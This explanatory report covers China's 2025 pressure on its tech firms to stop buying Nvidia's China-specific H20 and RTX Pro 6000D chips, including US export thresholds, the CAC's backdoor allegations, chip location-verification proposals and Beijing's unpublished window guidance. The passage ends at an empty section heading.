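# China's 2025 campaign against buying Nvidia's China-specific AI chips

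## The chips, the export rules and the agencies involved

In the second half of 2025, the Chinese government pressed the country's largest technology companies to stop buying AI chips that Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, had designed for them. The chips were the H20, used in data centres, and the RTX Pro 6000D, a cheaper card for workstations and servers. Both are China-specific, meaning Nvidia weakened them to fall under US limits on exports to China. The pressure started within weeks of Washington's decision in July 2025 to let H20 sales resume. Until then, the US government had imposed nearly all the restrictions on this trade. By 2026, Nvidia chips that required a US export licence also needed Chinese import approval to reach buyers on the mainland.

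### Training, inference and memory

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is essentially a list of billions of numbers called weights. Running it means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first built for video games, suit the job because they do thousands of these operations at once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites estimates that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of AI chip revenue and that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade.

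Developers need the chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights on very large amounts of data, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.

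*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank IFP, gives the rule of thumb that training is usually limited by arithmetic capacity and inference by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. This holds only roughly, since training needs plenty of bandwidth too. Patel and Singh explain that when a chatbot answers a prompt, the chip first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every new token, it has to read the weights from memory again, along with a growing record of the conversation, and it uses each weight only once before moving on, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

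For example, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, so it takes 17.5 milliseconds to read all the weights once and can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100, the full-strength chip from which Nvidia derived the H20, does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast but reads only 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 48 tokens a second.

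Serving many users at once changes the sum, because the chip can then use each weight for several of them per reading. Engineers handle this with the roofline model, in which a chip's usable speed is the smaller of two quantities:

speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is peak arithmetic, B is memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the job performs on each byte it reads. The arithmetic and bandwidth limits meet where I equals P divided by B. For the H20 at 8-bit precision, that is 296 trillion operations a second divided by 4.0 trillion bytes a second, or 74 operations per byte. For the H100 it is about 590. Liu (2026) calculates both figures in *Think Before You Grid-Search* and estimates that a large DeepSeek model generating text for 64 requests at once performs only about 11 operations per byte. Bandwidth therefore limits the speed of this job on either chip, and most of the H100's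 extra arithmetic capacity goes unused. These are mainly datasheet calculations, though Liu reached 81% of the H20's rated bandwidth in tests on a working cluster. For training, or for reading long prompts, I is much higher and the H100 is much faster.

### How Washington measures a chip

US export limits rest on a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that licenses such exports (BIS for short):

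TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 is there because datasheets count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. So in practice, the calculation is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its 8-bit speed of 296 trillion operations a second gives the same result, since 296 × 8 = 2,368. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, which doesn't use the shortcut. According to a footnote on Nvidia's datasheet, the H100's dense speed is half the advertised figure, so its result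 is about 15,800 (1,979 ÷ 2 × 16).

The main threshold is 4,800. The H20 comes in at a little under half of it and the H100 at more than three times. (IFP describes the H100 and the stronger H200 as almost ten times over the threshold. That ratio fits a lower line, at 1,600, which applies to chips that pack their performance into a small area.)

The H20's TPP is about half the limit because the rules have a second, lower tier. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a licence for China if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is 1.6 or more. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs one if its density is 3.2 or more. The H20's TPP is 2,368, so its density only has to stay below 3.2, which requires more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote when the H20 first surfaced that Nvidia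 was "perfectly straddling the line" on both performance and density.

This calculation does not include memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could sell China a chip with a seventh of the H100's computing power and better memory. A separate US rule controls exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips use, but it exempts HBM already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company that could not freely import the memory by itself could therefore get 96 gigabytes of it attached to an H20.

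| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB HBM | 4.0 TB/s |
| RTX Pro 6000D | no comparable figure | not known | 84 GB GDDR7 | just under 1.4 TB/s (reported) |
| H200 | about 990 | about 15,800 | 141 GB HBM | 4.8 TB/s |

The H200 figures come from Nvidia's own specifications. The H20 figures are harder to check. A would-be buyer, 12150073, could find no official datasheet and was told to try the sales team, according to the Nvidia developer forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*. The H20 figures here come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and Liu uses the same ones. They come to just under 2,400, which supports them because a chip designed around the US rule should fall there.

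The evidence for the RTX Pro 6000D is thinner. Tom's Hardware found no formal specifications from Nvidia and relied on several sources for a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below what it describes as an export limit of 1.4 terabytes a second. The memory size of 84 gigabytes comes from a video teardown that Club386 covered in *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*. Club386 also gives a speed of 97 trillion operations a second, but for general floating-point work, not the matrix arithmetic that TPP measures. The card uses GDDR7, a cheaper memory than HBM, as TrendForce notes in *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D*. It would generate at most about 20 tokens a second on the 70-gigabyte model above, compared with 57 for the H20, which made it a poor replacement for the H20 in inference.

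### Washington's changes of course, April to August 2025

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. BIS restricted those a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

In April 2025 the US government also restricted the H20, this time based on bandwidth. On 9 April it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence for export to China, as did any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of the links between chips) or a combination of the two. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The notice does not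 give the 1.4-terabyte limit, which comes from press reports. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. In May it reported a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025) for a quarter in which it still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, about a tenth of its revenue.

In mid-July the administration reversed itself and said it would license H20 sales. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described the April control as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the two governments had held trade talks in May and June. Export Compliance Daily (2025), which reported the remark, pointed out that Bessent had told Congress a month earlier that the London deal was no "quid pro quo". The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the timing favours the July one. That month BIS also dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software, after China had agreed to resume licensing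 exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

The US government granted the licences in August on the unusual condition that Nvidia and its American rival AMD pay it 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China. At the rate of H20 sales early in the year, Nvidia would have paid close to $700 million a quarter. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that officials there had not expected this and that some of the agency's lawyers learned of it from the news. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst who spoke to Fortune (2025), thought the trade truce had already led to the decision to grant the licences, and saw the payment as an added chance to raise some money.

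The payment was also legally doubtful. The Congressional Research Service cites the clause of the US Constitution that forbids taxes on exports, and a statute that bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. Whether either applies depends on what the payment is, which the Service left open.

### The Chinese agencies and the buyers

No single Chinese ministry is in charge of chip imports. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, led the campaign. It regularly summons companies to formal interviews (*yuetan*) at which they must explain themselves. At the end of July, it summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 had hidden tracking and shutdown functions.

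The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, approves large investment projects and has a say in how much energy data centres may use, which gives it leverage over the companies building them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and manufacturing, including the domestic chipmakers that stand to gain when a foreign supplier loses orders. Officials at agencies like these can steer companies through window guidance, meaning unpublished instructions that have no formal legal text but that companies usually obey. They did this with the H20. The General Administration of Customs can inspect shipments, question their paperwork and delay them at the border.

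Another agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, enforces competition law. When it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. In September 2025 it announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of that approval. It was enforcing Nvidia's duty to supply Chinese customers at a time when other agencies were telling those customers not to buy.

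The most important buyers were ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot; Alibaba, which runs online shops, a large cloud-computing business and the Qwen family of AI models; and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. McGuire counts these three and the search company Baidu as China's equivalents of the big American cloud providers. They train their own models, but they also serve very large numbers of users every day. This work is called inference, and the H20 does it well. All of them need the goodwill of Chinese regulators for the rest of their business.

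### The main steps of the campaign

- **Mid-July 2025:** Washington says that it will let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China.
- **31 July 2025:** The CAC summons Nvidia over the alleged hidden functions in the H20.
- **Early August 2025:** The United States licenses H20 sales, and the 15% arrangement becomes public.
- **12 August 2025:** News breaks that Chinese authorities are urging companies to avoid the H20.
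- **15 September 2025:** China's competition regulator announces that Nvidia has broken the anti-monopoly law.
- **Mid-September 2025:** The CAC reportedly bars ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms from buying the RTX Pro 6000D.
- **October 2025:** Reports emerge of Chinese customs officers stepping up checks on Nvidia chip shipments.
- **8 December 2025:** The Trump administration announces that it will allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip not designed for China.
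- **January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security moves to case-by-case licensing for chips such as the H200.
- **2026:** Chinese authorities decide on H200 imports case by case.

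## The accusation that the H20 could be tracked and switched off

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington changed its mind on the H20, the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia that day over "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets an outsider access or control a device without its owner's consent.

### What the CAC alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, includes a full translation of the announcement, which was only a few sentences long. The CAC wrote that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It said US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported advanced chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature.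 It required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s sold to China, and to submit supporting documents.

The CAC did not state outright that the H20 contains either function, and it mentioned the H20 only in the demand at the end. The experts' supposed remark was about Nvidia's chips in general. The lawmakers were asking for a feature, which suggests they thought the chips lacked it.

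News organisations read this differently. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), from a Chinese business news group, took the CAC to mean that the tracking and shutdown technologies were "built into the chip". The state news agency Xinhua was more cautious. Its English report, published by China Daily as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said Nvidia's chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks, without naming who had made the allegation. The German technology site heise, in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), knew of no confirmation that such mature technology existed and could not tell which experts the CAC meant.

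The lawmakers are easier to identify. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, connects the CAC's remark to a bill from two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster. Foster, who trained as a physicist, had said in May, "I know that we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. The CAC may have had such remarks in mind, but in this one Foster was talking about what engineers could do and did not mention the H20 or switching chips off.

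### What a summons can lead to

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs matches these to articles 56, 44 and 64 respectively. All three articles broadly allow an authority that finds a significant security risk to call in the people responsible and require them to remove it. The articles concern network operators, data processing and companies that handle personal information. A chip seller doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, because its customers run the networks and hold the data.

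Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better, because it covers companies that fail to repair or report security defects in their products. The authority first orders a repair and issues a warning. It can impose a fine only if the company refuses or if harm results. Geopolitechs puts the fine at 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for the company and 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for the managers directly responsible. The maximum fine for the company, about $70,000, equaled roughly two minutes of H20 sales at the rate of a quarter earlier that year, when Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips.

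A cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The thirteen ministries in the review system, including the NDRC and the Ministry of State Security, can flag a product they think affects national security. The Cybersecurity Review Office then needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission to start a review. If a product fails, operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, can no longer buy it, and private companies may become wary too, as the American memory maker Micron found in 2023.

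The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, and Chinese officials had not publicly mentioned one. A summons can also end without further action. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025), a commentary drawn from the consultancy The Asia Group's notes to clients, gave the example of Walmart, which the authorities had summoned that March. Chen expected H20 sales to stay strong.

### Where the allegation came from

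Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, posted a warning on its WeChat account. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry wrote that some foreign chips, smart devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors that would let the manufacturer turn on a camera or microphone or collect data in the background. The H20, a server component, has no camera or microphone. The ministry suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential posts. It also recommended ordinary precautions such as installing updates, checking device logs and watching for abnormal network traffic.

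Later that week the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. In a passage that Geopolitechs reproduces, the plan recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices explore using "new and existing location verification features", which check what country a chip is in, to make sure that advanced AI chips are not in "countries of concern". The passage does not identify any existing features, but a Chinese official could easily have read "existing" as an admission that some chips already had them.

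The lawmakers' demand came from the Chip Security Act of May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill from the Republican Tom Cotton would give exporters 180 days to put location verification on the chips it covers. They would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere other than the place on its licence, or if someone had tampered with it. Stronger "secondary" protections would follow in stages. The proposal also covered high-end gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 5090, according to heise.

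All of this was aimed at smuggling. But Washington had agreed to license H20 sales to China, so the chips were expected to be there. A location check would matter mainly if a licensed buyer passed the chip on to a forbidden one, such as a military laboratory. A company running a chatbot had much more to fear from a remote shutdown than from a location check.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, lists periodic on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and location checks through a trusted server. These measures only establish where a chip is, so the bill's sponsors were not obviously asking for a way to switch it off. But the draft also lets the Commerce secretary choose other mechanisms, and Chinese officials had some reason to wonder what a future secretary might choose.

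### The Chip Security Act since the summons

The bill had not advanced since its introduction when the CAC referred to it. A version from the end of August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have given the Commerce secretary a year to require location verification on covered chips before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the H20 was covered, one already in China would have needed location verification before it could be transferred there.

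On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. In a release from the committee, the chairman of the House's China committee said the bill would advance the AI Action Plan by implementing location verification. The text was looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants a stricter law, quotes a requirement for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department could satisfy that requirement with periodic inspections and never require a chip to send a signal. A June 2026 version on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) opens with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them.

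By July 2026 the bill was likely to be added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against Chinese access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to a news report on Senator Banks' website (Office of Senator Banks, *Tech*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The bill's chances improved in November after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates made this connection in a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset.

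Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

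### How to locate a chip, and how to switch one off

The location method that matters most here works by timing a message, known as a ping. A check could go like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and stops the clock.
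4. Other servers repeat the test from other places.

The time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here t is the round-trip time, p is the time the chip takes to prepare its reply and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds, with p close to zero, puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If a chip licensed for export to Singapore ended up in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the round trip to a server in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may only mean that the network is bad.

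Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed above, 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond on the round trip. The method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also doesn't show who is using a chip, and the user could be renting it from another country. Well-resourced adversaries might also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

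Remote shutdown requires more hardware or software than tracking. The chip must receive a command, check that it is genuine and then stop computing in a way that the owner can't reverse. A chip that can sign a random number already has part of what this requires, because the same kind of key can authenticate commands, but signing doesn't require a circuit or program that can disable the chip.

The two also differ when the owner cuts the chip's connection to the outside world. A ping and a shutdown command both fail then, but a designer could still make the chip shut down by having it stop unless it receives a new permission code every few weeks. Chinese data centres couldn't protect themselves from such a chip by disconnecting it, but they would discover the mechanism quickly, because a disconnected chip would stop working.

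Nobody appears to have shown publicly that the H20 has a remote shutdown of either kind, or that it reports its location without its owner's knowledge.

### Nvidia's denials and the Chinese state media

On the day of the summons, Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, reported the denial and described the American proposals (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*).

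State media were not satisfied, and a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called on Nvidia to produce convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further than the CAC had, claiming that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor. It also said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, and reminded readers that they could choose not to buy it.

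Between these two attacks, Nvidia published a longer statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber argues against American "pundits and policymakers" who want kill switches in chips, and concedes that some people suspect these already exist. He does not mention China or the H20.

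Reber's main argument is that any hidden control is a weakness that hackers and hostile states can also find. His example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read the traffic, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers found flaws that could let attackers tamper with the chip, and its existence damaged trust in the systems around it. Reber compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. He rejects a comparison with the "find my phone" feature because a phone's owner can turn that off.

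When *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip "back doors" for China* (Gülen, 2025) covered the dispute on 11 August, Nvidia's answer was still Reber's post. The post was clear enough, but Nvidia did not publish an outside examination of the H20 with it.

Reber had allowed for software that customers control, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had already demonstrated this in private. Nvidia repeated in its announcement that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes a statement to Reuters in which Nvidia said that neither it nor any "remote actor" could disable a GPU.

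The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the server sends readings from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, and Nvidia is making the program's code public so that customers can inspect it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the product as using these readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. According to a summary on daily.dev, the cryptographic check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, both newer than the H20's. Nvidia therefore wasn't offering the full check for the chip that the CAC had complained about, though this is weak evidence about what the H20's own hardware could do.

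### Testing the argument

The case that Chinese officials and state media made against the H20 depends on four claims:

1. Techniques for locating and disabling a chip from a distance exist.
2. The H20 contains them.
3. Washington could use them against the chip's Chinese owners.
4. Chinese companies should therefore avoid the chip.

The first claim has held up well for location, though the industry disputed it for a time. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which retells an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the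 magazine asked it to confirm this, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also notes. Nvidia's own product is better evidence. Remote shutdown is possible in principle, but the CAC offered no evidence for its statement that Nvidia's version was mature.

The claim about the H20 itself is the weakest. Nvidia had sold the chip in China since late 2023, apart from the interruption in 2025, so Chinese engineers had well over a year to watch its network traffic and take it apart. Chips that regularly sent their location abroad would probably have left traces. A dormant shutdown function would be much harder to find, so the lack of evidence does not rule one out. But the CAC made the accusation, and it does not appear to have published any technical or legal finding after the summons, or to have announced that Nvidia's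 explanations satisfied it.

People close to the CAC gave Chen a more modest reason for the summons. They said the regulator was worried that the United States might one day threaten China's security by disabling Nvidia's chips remotely, and that it wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip companies. This worry is much easier to defend than a claim that the H20 already has a flaw. It also changes what Nvidia could usefully say in reply, because even if an inspection showed that today's H20 is clean, it couldn't show what Congress or the Commerce Department would require of next year's chips, or of the software updates that Nvidia supplies for old ones.

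Later events have made the worry about tracking look more reasonable. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify their chips' locations for BIS audits. American pressure had turned the tool from optional to compulsory for these customers in about a year, before any law demanded it. In Malaysia, where new US rules require a licence for advanced chips, the American server supplier International Computer Concepts was ready to install it if that helped with approvals, its head of global sales told Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. None of this involves switching chips off, and a Chinese operator could still block outgoing signals.

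Even if the worry is reasonable, avoiding the H20 is only one way to deal with it, and a difficult one for a company short of computing power. A buyer could keep the chips off the public internet, test every update before installing it and use domestic chips for sensitive work. The Ministry of State Security had recommended monitoring and updates, and suggested domestic hardware only for key confidential posts. Refusing new H20s would also not reduce any risk from those already running in Chinese data centres.

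The security case was therefore strongest for the government and the military, which could not accept even a small chance of losing their computers in a crisis, and much weaker for an online shop or a chatbot. Officials made some allowance for this at first. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that they were discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, but most strongly for government and national security work.

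## How companies were told to stop buying

In August, officials warned companies about the H20 in unpublished letters. Reporters learned of the letters, and of nearly every other instruction in the campaign, from anonymous sources. If these accounts are right, the authorities advised companies in September 2024 to prefer domestic chips, and a little over a year later banned foreign chips from new data centres built with state money.

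### How window guidance works

The term "window guidance" comes from Japanese central banking. China's central bank began using the practice in the late 1990s to tell commercial banks informally which industries to lend to and which to avoid. *Out of the window?* (Dikau and Volz, 2021) found that the central bank and the banking regulator used it for years to steer loans towards clean energy. Dikau and Volz could study this because both institutions listed their targets in their regular reports. No comparable record of the chip instructions is known.

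Financial regulators also give guidance by word of mouth. They did so widely during the stock market turbulence of 2015 and 2016, and some investors complained that regulators were favouring some parties over others, according to Caixin Global's *China to End Verbal Guidance to Regulate Stock Market* (2018). The chip letters look more like a case in *Global banks ‘hassled’ by China’s mystery data rules*, from the trade publication Risk.net. Regulators gave new data guidelines to foreign banks one by one without publishing them, which left some firms uninformed.

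The guidance on chips has reportedly come from the MIIT, the NDRC and the CAC. They have delivered it through notices and meetings, and a local trade group helped spread it in 2024.

Chinese officials avoided announcing a ban because they did not want to hold back the country's AI start-ups or raise tensions with Washington, people familiar with the 2024 guidance told Bloomberg (Taipei Times, 2024). Guidance let them press companies to buy from Huawei while still tolerating Nvidia purchases the companies needed. They could also tighten it for one company and relax it for another without outsiders easily noticing.

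The Diplomat's *How to Read China's Unwritten Rules and Regulations* (2022) argues that this way of regulating suits fast-moving industries because officials can react before anyone has drafted a formal rule. According to the article, officials usually leave a new industry alone at first, then warn it informally, and write strict rules only if the warnings fail. Its example is peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match private lenders with borrowers. As fraud and defaults spread, senior officials signalled that the misbehaviour had to stop. In 2019 the government issued rules that effectively closed the industry.

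In theory, a company might have legal grounds to resist an unpublished instruction. Chinese courts can review written regulatory documents in some lawsuits. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court told them to do so where an agency had skipped required steps such as publication, or had added to the public's obligations without a legal basis, according to Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*. The same court has since ruled that antitrust guidance restating existing duties is not binding just because it uses mandatory wording, according to MLex's *China's top court clarifies legal status of antitrust administrative guidance* (2026). Neither concerned chips, and no chip buyer is known to have made such an argument.

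A buyer that challenged the guidance in court would be suing agencies that the rest of its business depends on. After what happened to the peer-to-peer lenders, it also couldn't assume that officials would stop at advice. Losing one order of chips is minor compared with these risks. Still, companies sometimes ignore guidance, especially when it is vague and the chips are scarce.

| News reports | Instruction | Agency | Evidence |
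|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Use fewer Nvidia chips and more domestic ones | MIIT and others | Unnamed people |
| March 2025 | Use energy-efficient chips in new data centres | NDRC | Documents and unnamed people |
| August 2025 | Avoid the H20, above all for government and security work | Several, mostly unnamed | More than six unnamed people |
| September 2025 | Stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel orders | CAC | Three unnamed people, plus a second outlet's own sources |
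| November 2025 | Use only domestic AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Unknown | Two unnamed people |

### Early advice and an energy standard

In their 2024 guidance, regulators mildly discouraged companies from buying the H20 and pointed them to Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese makers of AI chips. One of Bloomberg's sources said that some companies were ignoring the guidance and rushing to buy H20s before an expected American ban, while also buying Huawei chips to please Beijing.

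The NDRC applied pressure through energy-efficiency rules, introduced in 2024, for chips in new data centres and in extensions to old ones. The H20 did not meet them. Few people outside the industry knew this until the Financial Times reviewed NDRC documents in March 2025. Harici's *Beijing’s energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*, a detailed retelling of that story, adds that the commission had spent several months quietly discouraging Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from buying the chip.

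The American rules may be part of the reason the H20 has trouble meeting the standard. TPP is a measure of arithmetic performance that doesn't account for power use. A chip that Nvidia has slowed down to stay under the limit still has to power its fast memory, so it tends to do less arithmetic per watt than the full-strength version. Nvidia hinted at this in its response to the story. According to Quartz, it said its products were highly efficient, but also that export controls should let American firms offer the most energy-efficient products possible. Nvidia had prepared changes to the H20 that would satisfy the NDRC but make the chip less competitive, and it was trying to arrange a meeting with the commission's chairman, Zheng Shanjie.

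Officials did not enforce the standard strictly, and H20 orders rose sharply in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that set off a boom in demand. Some buyers also avoided the standard, which applied only to new construction, by replacing older chips in existing data centres with H20s. Companies that broke the rules could still face an on-site inspection and a fine, so the NDRC could use the standard to act against the H20 whenever it chose.

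### The letters of August 2025

Bloomberg's August story, which Advisor Perspectives republished in full, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people familiar with the policy discussions in Beijing. It says Chinese authorities had been sending the letters to a range of firms for several weeks. The stricter advice on government and national security work applied to private companies as well as state enterprises. Bloomberg's sources said the letters were not an outright ban. The article compares them to China's restrictions on Tesla cars and iPhones, which barred both from certain institutions and locations but left them on general sale.

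In some letters, according to one of the sources, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of domestic chips, whether the purchases were necessary given the domestic options, and whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. A company could justify buying H20s only by telling the government that Chinese chips were not good enough for the job. Officials with proof of a backdoor would have had little need to ask customers about security problems, though they may have been looking for further examples.

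Other news organisations described stronger pressure. According to Asia Times, the American technology publication *The Information* reported that the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their H20 orders while the government investigated security risks. Reuters reported that authorities had summoned companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, to explain their purchases. These accounts are consistent with Bloomberg's if most firms received advice and the largest buyers were told to wait. In early September the large firms were still waiting to hear whether Nvidia would process their H20 orders, which suggests that they did not think the chip was permanently off limits.

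Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at the think tank RAND, thought the uncertainty was useful to Beijing. It could create a captive market just large enough to absorb Huawei's output, while companies kept buying H20s to meet the remaining demand. Guidance suits this purpose better than a ban because officials can tighten it as domestic production grows. One person with direct knowledge of the discussions told Bloomberg that officials were considering stricter guidance for a wider range of uses, but that the talks were at an early stage.

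Nvidia replied that the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure" and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations. Nvidia was conceding the government market, where the guidance was strictest, and defending the rest, which was worth far more to it. The CAC and the MIIT did not respond to Bloomberg. The next day, Reuters asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian about the letters. "I am not familiar with what you mentioned," he said, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 13, 2025*.

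It is hard to say how many purchases the letters prevented. Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under its new licences by mid-September, partly because the US government had not yet worked out how to collect its 15% share of the revenue.

### The order against the RTX Pro 6000D

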